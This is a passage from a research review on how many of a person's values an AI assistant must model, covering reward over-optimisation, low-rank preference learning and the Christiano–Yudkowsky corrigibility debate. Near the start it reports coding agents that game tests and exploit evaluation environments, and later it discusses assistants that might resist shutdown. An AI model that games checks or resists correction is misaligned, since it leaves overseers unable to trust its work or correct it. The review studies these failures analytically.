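where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards among answers, and p the chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate for a new request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit, though it can lead to over-optimisation.

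Even if p is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the gain that 600 comparisons give would take about 130 billion comparisons, ignoring constants.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well at every size, though for the smallest reward model they couldn't distinguish it from growth proportional to log M. Their theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so, like Marklund and colleagues' theorem, it leaves out the shared features that could let an assistant learn a great deal from a few comparisons.

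Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

### Coding agents that satisfy the test

Current coding agents often pass tests without doing the intended work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, the models behind these agents tend to get the answer from somewhere instead of working it out. Some detected that they were in a test environment and exploited it anyway.

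Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the test. In *SpecBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 hacked its reward in 84.0% of cases on one set of coding tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex did so in 70.5%, but its hacks opened larger gaps between measured and real performance. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, at 13.9%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which covers 21 games with deliberate loopholes, also found that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

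*SpecBench* includes one result about stronger optimisation, which is that the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents got more steps. This may be partly an effect of a larger option set, since more steps allow longer plans, but more steps also give an agent more time to find a flaw in the scoring.

These results are hard to fit into any of the three explanations. A score that counts passed tests omits whether the program works, so in that sense it lacks a feature. But the developers knew they wanted working programs, and the agent may have known this too. Teaching the agent more about their values wouldn't necessarily change its behaviour if it was still pursuing the score.

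### What a clean test would change

None of these experiments enlarges the option set while keeping everything else the same. A clean test could start with a simulated person who cares about 20 features and an assistant that knows the exact weights of five and nothing about the rest. The assistant would use a planner that always finds the best option by its own reward, so neither better search nor reward-model error could affect the result.

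The researchers would then add options in stages without removing any. At each stage, they would measure the assistant's regret and count how many missing features it needed to bring regret below a fixed limit. This number could rise or fall, because a new option can make old comparisons irrelevant, as with the package of lessons. A second run with all 20 features but imprecise weights would show how much regret comes from imprecision alone.

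The result would still depend on which side effects the researchers gave the new options. If those options only recombined the same five features, they would require no further weights. A more realistic version could give one language-model agent the same instructions and information about a person throughout, but start with access only to her calendar, then add her email, and then her bank account. She would judge the outcomes, including any she had never thought to mention.

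## Human preference data and the number of factors behind it

The simulations and experiments so far mostly used values that researchers had written or assigned. Data on real people's preferences often comes from showing someone two chatbot responses to the same request and asking which is better. If a few factors explain these choices well, an assistant might need only a few numbers to describe each person's preferences.

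### A short description of each person

Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each response, where every cell says how much that person likes that response. The table is *low-rank* if a few shared factors, weighted differently for each person, are enough to reproduce it. In symbols,

P = W R

where P is the table, R gives each response's score on each factor, and W gives each person's weights. Suppose there are four responses and the only factors are detail and friendliness.

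| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Friendliness | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Maya (cares only about detail) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Tom (half and half) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Priya (¼ detail, ¾ friendliness) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 1 |

The saving is tiny here, but it grows quickly with the size of the table. A full table for 1,000 people and 10,000 responses has ten million cells, and five factors can reproduce it with 55,000 numbers.

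The factors also make it easier to learn about somebody new. Suppose Leo's two weights add up to 1 as well. If he prefers B to A, his weight on detail must be below one half. If he also prefers C to B, that weight must be above one third. The model can now rank all four responses for him (C, B, A, D) without his exact weight.

### LoRe and its correction

A chatbot can write far too many different responses to list in a table. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore calculate the factor scores from the text. An existing reward model turns each request x and response y into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x,y). LoRe learns a matrix A that converts this list into B factor scores, and person i's reward is

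rewardᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ · A e(x,y)

The weights in wᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. Choices follow the noisy-choice model described earlier. For a new person, LoRe keeps A fixed and learns only the weights.

Bose and colleagues tried values of B between 2 and 50 and kept whichever predicted held-out choices best. The chosen B therefore works well for prediction, but it may differ from the number of things people care about. The table shows the accuracy they reported for new people.

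| Dataset | People | Choices from each new person | One reward function for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 2,000 (simulated) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 40 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 1,286 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated people in the first row were mixtures of ten existing reward models, so ten factors were bound to be enough. The PRISM result looks much more impressive because PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 real people in 75 countries on conversations with language models. A ten-point gain from four choices per person would suggest that people differ in only a few ways.

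That result is unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released LoRe code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. When they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that this bug caused the higher published figures. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the other two datasets.

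The bug in the data also collapsed all of LoRe's factors into one that detected the punctuation, which made people's preferences look simpler than they were.

### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

Reward Basis Decomposition splits each person's weights into two parts:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δᵤ is how person u differs. Either part can be negative, so a single factor can represent something that one person likes and another dislikes. Setting every δᵤ to zero and measuring accuracy again shows how much the personal part contributes.

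Personal terms contributed almost nothing to prediction accuracy on Community Alignment or PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people from Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries. Half of the 200 had made at least 225 usable choices. The new method predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model and 61% for the corrected LoRe, which had largely memorised its training data. Removing all the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personal terms did not help for the 37 people with at least 250 choices either, and the results on PRISM were similar.

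Learning about new people didn't improve the model's accuracy. The next table shows the results for 60 people from Community Alignment whose choices were not in the training data.

| Choices from each new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The method can detect personal differences when they are strong. With 60 artificial people who often had opposite tastes, it predicted 91% of choices using each person's own weights, compared with 52% using one shared set. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But even among the artificial people, the method matched only about half to the right profile. Real people may well have weaker differences that it misses, or differences that the 4,096 numbers don't capture.

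### What the factors mean

Different factors can produce the same predictions, so we can't safely name the factors and treat them as a person's values. In the example above, we could replace detail and friendliness with their sum and their difference. Priya's weights would change from ¼ and ¾ to ½ and −¼, but every number in her row would stay the same, so we could not tell from any choice she made which pair of factors was the real one. LoRe's ban on negative weights rules out some of these substitutions, but it also makes some tastes impossible to represent with few factors.

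Eldagla and colleagues instead asked what the shared part rewards. To find the direction for each quality, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that quality. The shared part pointed slightly towards confidence, helpfulness and fluency, among other qualities, but the match was weak, at most 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels for these directions were also unreliable. When a second model wrote the pairs from the same instructions, the new direction for "repetition" was nearly perpendicular to the first and leaned slightly the opposite way.

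### Known characteristics and assumed ranks

An assistant may already know something about a new person, such as their age or education. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use this information in the reward:

reward = xᵀ Θ φ(s,a)

where x describes the person, φ(s,a) describes response a to request s, and Θ says how each characteristic of the person affects their taste for each feature of the response. With 20 personal characteristics and 4,096 response features, Θ has 81,920 entries. If it has rank 3, about 12,350 numbers are enough.

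Lee and colleagues prove that a low rank reduces how much data their method needs, and they find the same in simulations. The method's advantage over methods that ignore the low rank shrank as the true rank rose from 1 to 5. They also tested it on real chatbot responses from PersonalLLM, but they generated the people's characteristics at random and built a low-rank Θ themselves. Their results show what an assistant gains if preferences are low-rank, but don't establish whether people's preferences are low-rank.

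### When a personal model helps

A personal model can be useful only if people disagree in ways that are consistent enough to learn. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets that differ greatly in this respect.

| Dataset | Comparisons where anyone disagreed | How often the majority choice matched each person's |
|---|---|---|
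| P-SOUPS (artificial) | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries (real people) | 49% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM (artificial) | 87% | 33–93% |

Personal models gained the most on P-SOUPS, whose designers made users disagree by giving them opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The models gained little on the Reddit summaries, the only data here in which real people made the choices. Dong and colleagues estimate that people probably agree with their own earlier choices at most 90% of the time. If so, even a perfect personal model of the Reddit annotators could beat the majority's choice by only about three to nine points.

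Average accuracy can hide the users who benefit most from personalization. In PersonalLLM, the majority choice matched one simulated user only 33% of the time, and a reward model trained on all users failed for that user. A separate model for each user preserved the minority preferences. A model that also learned from other users preserved them only partly, but it was the most accurate on average, by up to 6%. A different method needed between 30 and 300 choices from a new simulated user to perform nearly as well as a model trained on all of that user's data.

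On the two artificial datasets, training models for individual users also reduced their performance on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. The models lost some of the qualities nearly everyone wants as they learned what made each user different.

### Counting factors in the responses

Researchers can also look for factors without knowing who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtracted the numbers representing the rejected response from those representing the preferred one. They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

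This gives 2,048 or 4,096 directions, depending on the model that processes the text. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100. The first component was the most accurate overall, and most of the other strong ones came before the fortieth. With the smaller model, one component alone picked the preferred response in 96% of comparisons about humour, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. For safety, no single component was more accurate than the ordinary model.

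Picking the best of 100 components for each quality inflates these results. With about 80 comparisons per quality, the best of 100 components that guessed at random would typically score about 64%. The humour result is far above that, so the component clearly detects something. But principal component analysis measures how much pairs of responses vary, and the data pool everybody's choices, so the components can't show how many factors distinguish one person from another.

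Other studies name their factors. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses 21 categories of preference and finds that their shares differ by topic. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) trains 20 specialised reward models, one of which handles requests for advice about personal or professional difficulties. The researchers set that number in advance, so it can't be evidence that people have 20 values. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses 15 dimensions for chatbot responses.

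The dimensions in *From Weights to Words* also explain little individually. The largest, practicality, accounts for 2.5% of the variance in people's choices among chatbot responses, followed by authenticity at 1.8%. A separate list for wine starts with traditional style, sweetness and fruit intensity, and its 15 dimensions together account for at most about 17.5% of the variance. The two lists have little in common because wines and chatbot responses vary in different qualities.

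Even fewer factors can describe people's answers to moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine project asks people whom a self-driving car should save. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that three rankings of the possible victims describe the human answers. A ranking that favours vulnerable people accounts for 59% of the comparisons, and one that favours people of high status accounts for 26%. Averaging everyone's answers would have hidden the preference for high status. But the rankings cover only the kinds of people who appear in the dilemmas, not the participants' other values.

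### Why long lists and short ones can both be right

At the other extreme, some methods find tens of thousands of features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the feature numbers exceed 57,000. Feature 36785 responds to guidance and encouragement and has a weight of only 0.00036 in the final reward. Feature 57250 responds to mathematical reasoning. Many of these features describe kinds of text rather than values, but a list of every value that people mention in conversation could also be very long.

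Such a list can be accurate even if a few factors predict most choices, partly because its labels overlap. Someone who wants a response to be honest usually also wants it to be candid and frank. Eldagla and colleagues found that their 11 named qualities covered about 3.5 independent directions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. Some of this overlap may come from the reward model, which might fail to separate qualities that people can easily tell apart.

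Many values also matter only occasionally. Suppose a value decides one comparison in a thousand, and a model that hasn't learned it guesses at random on those comparisons. Learning the value raises accuracy on them from 50% to 100%, but raises overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. In the Community Alignment tests, the measured effect of the personal terms varied by about 0.19 points between runs, so nobody would notice the improvement. Yet a person might care about that value more than any other, for example if it concerns telling her employer about an illness.

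The number of factors an assistant must learn about a person depends on how it will use them. A few may be enough to predict which of two ordinary responses someone will prefer. But an assistant that could contact the employer of someone who is ill needs to know about the illness, even if the subject never came up in the preference data.

### Why low-rank preferences needn't be simple

People's shared values can be complex even when the rank is low, because low rank only describes how people differ. Suppose 1,000 bidders in an auction for 20 items all assign the same values to the 1,048,575 possible bundles, and no bundle's value can be predicted from the others. The table of people and bundles has rank one, because a single row describes everybody, but an auctioneer would still have to learn more than a million numbers. Similarly, when the personal terms added nothing in Community Alignment,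 the model still used a shared direction with 4,096 components.

An assistant can learn shared values from other people and save its questions for how a particular person differs. Low-rank data is therefore stronger evidence that an assistant needs to ask each person only a few questions than that it needs to know only a little about human values.

The table also contains only the responses that people saw. Suppose Maya, Tom and Priya also care about privacy, but all four responses protect it equally well. Privacy then cancels out of every comparison. If a fifth response would send the user's medical records to an insurer, their weights on privacy matter, but the old table contains no information about them. The number of factors depends on the options for the same reason that d* does.

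Preferences can differ even between two datasets of chatbot responses. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment. The original reward model predicted 63.6%, and a direction learned from Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. The datasets had different people, requests and responses, any of which could explain the gap.

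Short surveys also make the number of factors look smaller. Four choices between two responses can provide at most four bits about a person, which is too little to estimate many separate weights. Lee and colleagues choose the number of factors with a rule that penalizes each extra one, and the penalty is larger when data is scarce. In a simulation with 20 personal characteristics and 29 response features, a third factor must improve the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 0.030 to be included with 1,000 comparisons, but by only 0.004 with 10,000. A real factor that improves the fit by 0.01 would therefore appear only in the larger survey.

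Noise can create false factors that fit the training data, as happened when the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones. Researchers guard against this by keeping only factors that improve predictions on new data, but this also discards real factors too weak to stand out from the noise.

A fixed set of weights can also hide how one person's preferences vary between situations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that what people want depends on the task and situation, so someone may want directness in one context and tact in another. A model that gives her a single weight for directness will average over those contexts. If her weights on five factors could vary freely across 20 kinds of situation, the model would need 100 weights for her instead of five, though in practice many of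 them would probably be similar.

### Data that could show the rank rising

Testing whether more varied options reveal more factors would require following the same people as the options changed. Participants could first choose between differently worded versions of the same advice, then between different pieces of advice, and finally between plans that used their money, calendar and contacts. The researchers would count the factors needed at each stage to predict new choices to a given standard.

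Each stage would need the same number of choices per person, since extra data can reveal extra factors even when the options stay the same. Repeating some questions would show how consistent people are at each stage, and therefore how accurately any model could predict their choices. Community Alignment shows that researchers can collect hundreds of choices from one person, although its participants judged text rather than plans that would affect their lives.

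The most informative comparison would be between factors fitted to the wording choices and factors fitted to choices between plans. If weights learned from the wording choices predicted the plan choices as well as the new factors did, a small value model would still work after a large change in the options. If they didn't, the researchers would need to check whether people disagreed in new ways or had revealed a new concern that they all shared. A shared concern would leave the rank unchanged, even though the assistant would have more to learn.

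The features of the options would also have to vary independently. If every plan that saved money also gave away more personal data, one factor could predict all the choices, and researchers couldn't distinguish someone who doesn't mind spending money from someone who wants privacy.

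## Arguments about assistants far more capable than the people they serve

The arguments about very capable assistants come mostly from essays and the discussions beneath them. Paul Christiano wrote much of the case that such an assistant could manage with a small value model, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the case against this.

### Narrow and ambitious learning

In his Arbital essay, Christiano separates two things a system might do if it "learns what I want". One is *ambitious value learning*, which means learning a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. An assistant that succeeded could keep pursuing her goals after her death. It would need to know her views on population ethics and on technologies nobody has invented. People are unsure or contradict themselves on such questions, and Christiano doubts that there is always a fact about what she wants.

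*Narrow value learning* aims to learn the subgoals a person is pursuing now. The assistant may correct errors she would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with wildly different ones, even if it thinks those would serve her better in the end. Christiano is hopeful about this approach partly because some subgoals are very general. An assistant could use all its ingenuity to help her acquire resources or understand the world, and it could help her think more clearly without knowing what she will conclude.

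In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Rohin Shah defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour a person wants within some range of situations. An assistant that learns from her judgements can outperform her, unlike one that only imitates her, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. Shah ranks such systems by the range of situations they cover, from working out what food someone likes to pursuing her life goals. If the range covers every possible situation, narrow value learning becomes about as demanding as ambitious value learning. So an assistant with many powers may need broad knowledge of a person's values even if each of its jobs is narrow.

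### An assistant that accepts correction

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls an assistant *corrigible* if it helps a person find and correct its mistakes, keeps her informed, and leaves her in effective control of her resources. He expects an assistant that acts on her short-term preferences to be corrigible, because she prefers a corrigible assistant. When she presses the off button, the assistant switches off because that is what she wants. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't first work out whether its plan is good for her.

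Christiano thinks an assistant can predict that people want its off button to work and don't want to be lied to, even without an accurate model of their other preferences. Yudkowsky had suggested that such predictions seem easy only to humans. Christiano replies that judging whether a given plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a plan that does, so a system that can deceive a person should also be able to tell that the person would object.

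He is much less confident in an assistant that shares her long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of achieving them. If its version of her values is slightly wrong, it has a reason to stop her from correcting it. He thinks assistance games have this weakness, which Carey's criticism exposed.

Christiano also expects a corrigible assistant's errors to shrink. An assistant with even a rough picture of a person's preferences should know that she wants it to have a better one, so it will help to improve that picture and will design successors that do the same. He calls the starting points from which this works a "broad basin of attraction". He admits that the argument is informal, that some small changes to a mind would put it outside the basin, and that an assistant that learned to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations.

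A deferential assistant might still lose to rivals that act without asking. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the assumption that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous plan that gains them about as much flexible influence. If so, the assistant needn't lose, and the people don't have to know yet what they want the influence for. Christiano thinks the assumption is mostly true, but he lists many ways it could fail.

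These essays suggest the following argument, although Christiano doesn't set it out as a list:

1. Whatever else a person turns out to value, she can pursue it later if she stays informed, in control and well supplied with resources.
2. An assistant can learn that she wants this without an accurate model of her other values.
3. It can recognise actions that would mislead her or weaken her control.
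4. If an action would affect something else she cares about, it can consult her before it does serious harm.
5. It will help her to correct its remaining mistakes about what she wants.
6. Keeping her options open doesn't put her at a serious disadvantage against rivals with fixed goals.
7. A value model made up mainly of preferences about information, control and resources is therefore enough, however capable the assistant becomes.

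### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. He owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the outcome he specifies occurs. It doesn't understand English, so he specifies that his mother should be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The device has a button for him to press if he regrets a wish, and it makes any outcome in which he presses the button extremely unlikely. In this outcome, a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

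The man wanted his mother alive, but also healthy, free of trauma and in touch with her friends, and he would have preferred the dog to survive too. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish must include an entire human morality, because nobody can predict which values they will need to judge the path the device takes.

The strength of the pump matters as well as the wish. The final probability of each outcome is proportional to

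natural probability × (1 − probability of a reset)

Suppose the mother has a one in ten chance of an ordinary rescue and a one in a million chance of being thrown out by an explosion. The pump always resets if she stays inside and never resets if an explosion throws her out. If it also resets 99% of ordinary rescues, a rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. If it resets 99.9999% of them, an explosion is ten times as likely as a rescue. The wish omits the same values in both cases, but the omission is usually harmless with the weaker pump. The omitted-attributes theorem describes a similar pattern.

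In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing a single value can make the rest worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of friendship but not real friends would create only the feeling.

The loss from omitting one value depends on how values combine. If the total is the sum of ten equally important values, reducing one to zero loses a tenth of it. If the total is their product, reducing one to zero loses everything, and achieving 90% on each leaves only 35%. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives value being a product of factors as one reason the best futures may be hard to reach.

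The arguments in these essays apply most strongly to a system that nobody can interrupt. The pump can't ask questions, and the mind without boredom controls the whole future. But if an assistant without a concept of boredom planned the same holiday twice, the traveller could complain.

### Needing any value or needing every value

An assistant might need any of a person's values without needing all of them at once. Imagine that she has 100 values and that each possible plan affects three of them at random. The average number of values affected by at least one of M plans is

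100 × (1 − 0.97ᴹ)

which is 3 for one plan, 26 for ten plans and 95 for 100 plans. To find the best of 100 plans by itself, the assistant would need to know about 95 of her values. To propose one plan and ask about its effects, it would need to learn about only three.

The assistant will learn about roughly a quarter of her values before she accepts a plan if she rejects nine out of ten, and about nearly all of them if she rejects 999 out of 1,000. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how rare acceptable plans are. Real plans also aren't random, because an assistant that searches hard for the highest score on a few values is more likely to find plans that sacrifice the others, so more of its proposals may be bad.

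This way of saving questions also requires the assistant to tell her about the three effects that matter.

### Knowing what to mention

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide, but the genocide may not appear in any picture she notices unless the AI already considers it important. If she does see mass graves, perhaps in a news broadcast, and ranks that world low, the AI may learn only that she dislikes seeing such news.

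Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem. She can't predict all their effects, her understanding of the world may be wrong, and the actions may involve ideas she doesn't have. Genetic engineering, for example, might have made no sense to someone who lived before modern science.

Wentworth argues that these failures arise because people value things they can't directly observe, such as the happiness of strangers, and think about them using their own model of the world. An AI with a better model must work out what a person's concepts refer to, and some, such as ghosts, may refer to nothing. The person's past choices may not help, just as a traveller's trips during rail strikes couldn't show whether she wanted the strikers to win.

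Christiano's argument about deception covers an assistant that chooses a plan *because* it would mislead its user. It doesn't cover Wentworth's AI, which leaves out the genocide because it doesn't know that she would care. To avoid such mistakes, an assistant must know which effects she would want to hear about. It doesn't need a full model of her values, because it needn't know how much each effect matters to her or whether she would welcome it. But it does need a nearly complete list of the features that matter to her, and a missing feature was the more serious of the two failings described at the start.

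The list also has to be more reliable for larger plans. If an assistant recognises 99% of the effects she would care about, and its errors are independent, it will mention all of them 90% of the time when there are ten, but only 37% of the time when there are 100.

Christiano would presumably reply that the assistant gets better at recognising them, since he argues that a smarter system is less likely to fail to predict the person. De Font-Reaulx gives another reason for hope in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023). People's behaviour can't show everything they care about, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. He argues that human values have a structure that should make this easier. For example, an assistant that knows *why* a traveller refuses to fly at night may be able to predict how she feels about night trains.

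Either reply would reduce the number of questions but, as with the low-rank preference data, not the size of the value model.

### When consulting doesn't work

The robot that found worms in the apples could ask its owner which bin to use, but an assistant negotiating with software that replies in milliseconds can't consult its owner before every offer. Even if it asked only before irreversible steps, it would have to know which losses she would mind, because nearly everything it does is irreversible in some respect, including sending an email or using up an afternoon.

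Some commitments are useful only if nobody can reverse them. In the discussion of *Corrigibility*, one reader considers an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct the AI, the other couldn't rely on it. The AI could answer to a court instead, but somebody would have to design that court.

The person may also be unable to judge the options. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way for reasons nobody can follow. Its owners can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and lose many of the things the AI could do for them. He suggests having other AI systems help people evaluate such plans. That could work well for physics, where the helpers may only need to check the reasoning. For a plan with social consequences, they would also have to decide which consequences to mention.

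The way an assistant presents options affects what people choose, even if everything it says is true. When it lists hotels, it has to put one first, and that affects the traveller's choice, as would leaving out the prices. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and prove that it preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. They describe corrigibility as requiring the AI to follow a person's instructions without *inappropriately* influencing her. Somebody still has to decide which kinds of influence are inappropriate, and people may disagree about that as much as about other values.

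### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, thought Christiano used "short-term preferences" in two ways, and questioned him about it in the comments on the strategy-stealing essay. Christiano seemed to mean something like scheduling an appointment when he argued that an assistant would be safe, but something as broad as acquiring flexible influence when he argued that it could compete.

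Christiano replied that narrow learning was only one step in training, and that the finished assistant would serve a person's short-term preferences *on reflection*, meaning roughly what she would want if she had thought it through. He said this was necessary because a person often can't tell whether she is in control. When the researcher Abram Demski worried that such an assistant would feed people sweets, Christiano explained that preferences about the near future also take later consequences into account.

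That answer makes the proposal more sensible, but it also requires a larger model of the person's values. To predict what someone would want this week after reflecting and considering all the consequences, an assistant may need to know a great deal about what she wants from the rest of her life.

Dai also pointed out that the assistant might resist a real attempt to switch it off if it decided she would want it to continue on reflection. Christiano accepted that people's preferences on reflection might not favour corrigibility, but said developers might want to enforce it anyway as a precaution. Dai answered that the assistant would still have to learn how she wanted to reflect and whose reflection to follow, and neither seemed obviously easy to him.

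Dai asked what would happen under competition if the person didn't realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano replied that even an assistant that understood nothing about her could look for a strategy useful for many different goals. If she expected her rivals' resources to prove more useful, it could gather the same ones. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent, where you may know that it is gaining better positions and still have no answer except to let your own AI choose every move. That is harmless in chess because the rules define winning, but an assistant that took over someone's business would need to know what she would count as winning there.

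Christiano described an assistant that gathers resources "without costs that the user would consider serious". To meet that condition, the assistant must know far more about the user's values than the rest of the description requires. The mother's health, her state of mind and the dog's life could all be serious costs. Christiano's argument greatly reduces what the assistant must know about a person's long-term aims, since she can decide on those later, but it does much less to reduce what the assistant must know about the ways it could harm her in the meantime.

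### Penalising side effects

Some researchers have tried to avoid unknown harms by making an assistant change as little as possible. In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an assistant for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, it scores an action a in state s as

R(s,a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,nothing)|

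where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the assistant could pursue goal i afterwards, "nothing" means taking no action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In small simulated worlds, randomly chosen goals were often enough to prevent damage that the reward didn't mention.

Suppose an assistant has to free up storage for a business owner. Deleting her old records gains 5 points and archiving them gains 4. One of the other goals is to find an old invoice, and deleting the records lowers that goal's value by 10, while archiving them lowers it by 1. When these losses are weighted by a λ of 0.2, deleting scores 3 and archiving scores 3.8, so the assistant archives the records even though it doesn't know whether she will ever want an invoice.

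The assistant deletes them when λ is 0.05 and does nothing when λ is 5. The right strength depends on her values, specifically on how much the task matters to her compared with everything it might disturb.

The designer also has to choose what to compare each action with. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised simulated robots for making states of the world harder to reach. When they compared the world with its starting state, a robot had a reason to stop a person from eating sushi off a conveyor belt. When they compared it with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, a robot that had earned a reward for rescuing a vase had a reason to put it back in danger. They avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This comparison still assumes that doing nothing is acceptable, which it isn't for an assistant that looks after a patient.

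A penalty of this kind can also miss values that have little to do with options. If an assistant tells a cruel joke at a funeral, everyone can still do nearly everything they could before. Turner's formula also measures the assistant's own abilities, which might stay the same while the person's abilities decline.

Turner later suggested a condition called *non-obstruction*, which requires that, for every goal in some set, a person can pursue that goal at least as well with the assistant switched on as with it off. With a larger set, the designer can be less certain which goal is the person's, but the assistant can do less. If the set contains every possible goal, almost any action is forbidden, because some goal is always better served by leaving things as they were.

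*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) divides research into specifying values and tolerating errors, but notes that the two can overlap because avoiding catastrophe is itself a human value. Side-effect penalties require less knowledge of human values than the whole morality Yudkowsky considers necessary. They are most useful when the unknown harms involve lost options and a small loss in performance is acceptable.

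### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Max Harms takes the case for a small value model further than Christiano does. His plan, described in Robert Wiblin's interview with him, is to train an AI with deference to human control as its only objective and no moral values. Harms thinks a goal such as making the world good would give the AI a reason to resist shutdown. When he first set out the proposal in 2024, he agreed with Christiano that a nearly corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible. But he rejected Christiano's expectation that corrigibility would emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

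Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's 2025 series, concludes that the future could fall far short of what humanity could have achieved, even with abundance, no obvious catastrophe, and most people getting most of what they want for themselves. This supports the view that value is fragile, but it concerns a different standard, because an assistant could serve its principal very well in a future that falls short for everyone.

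The debate between Christiano's 2017 position and Yudkowsky's is still active, and neither has clearly won. Five posts from March to July 2026 link to Christiano's 2017 essay, including one called *Against Corrigibility* and another that introduces sceptics to approval-directed agents, a kind of assistant Christiano proposed.

Yudkowsky's later note on his essay shows that he, like Christiano, thinks a superintelligence could predict human values. They disagree about which values must guide the system's choices. Harms's AI would have only one aim, but it would still need to know which consequences people would care about in order to tell them what they were really approving.
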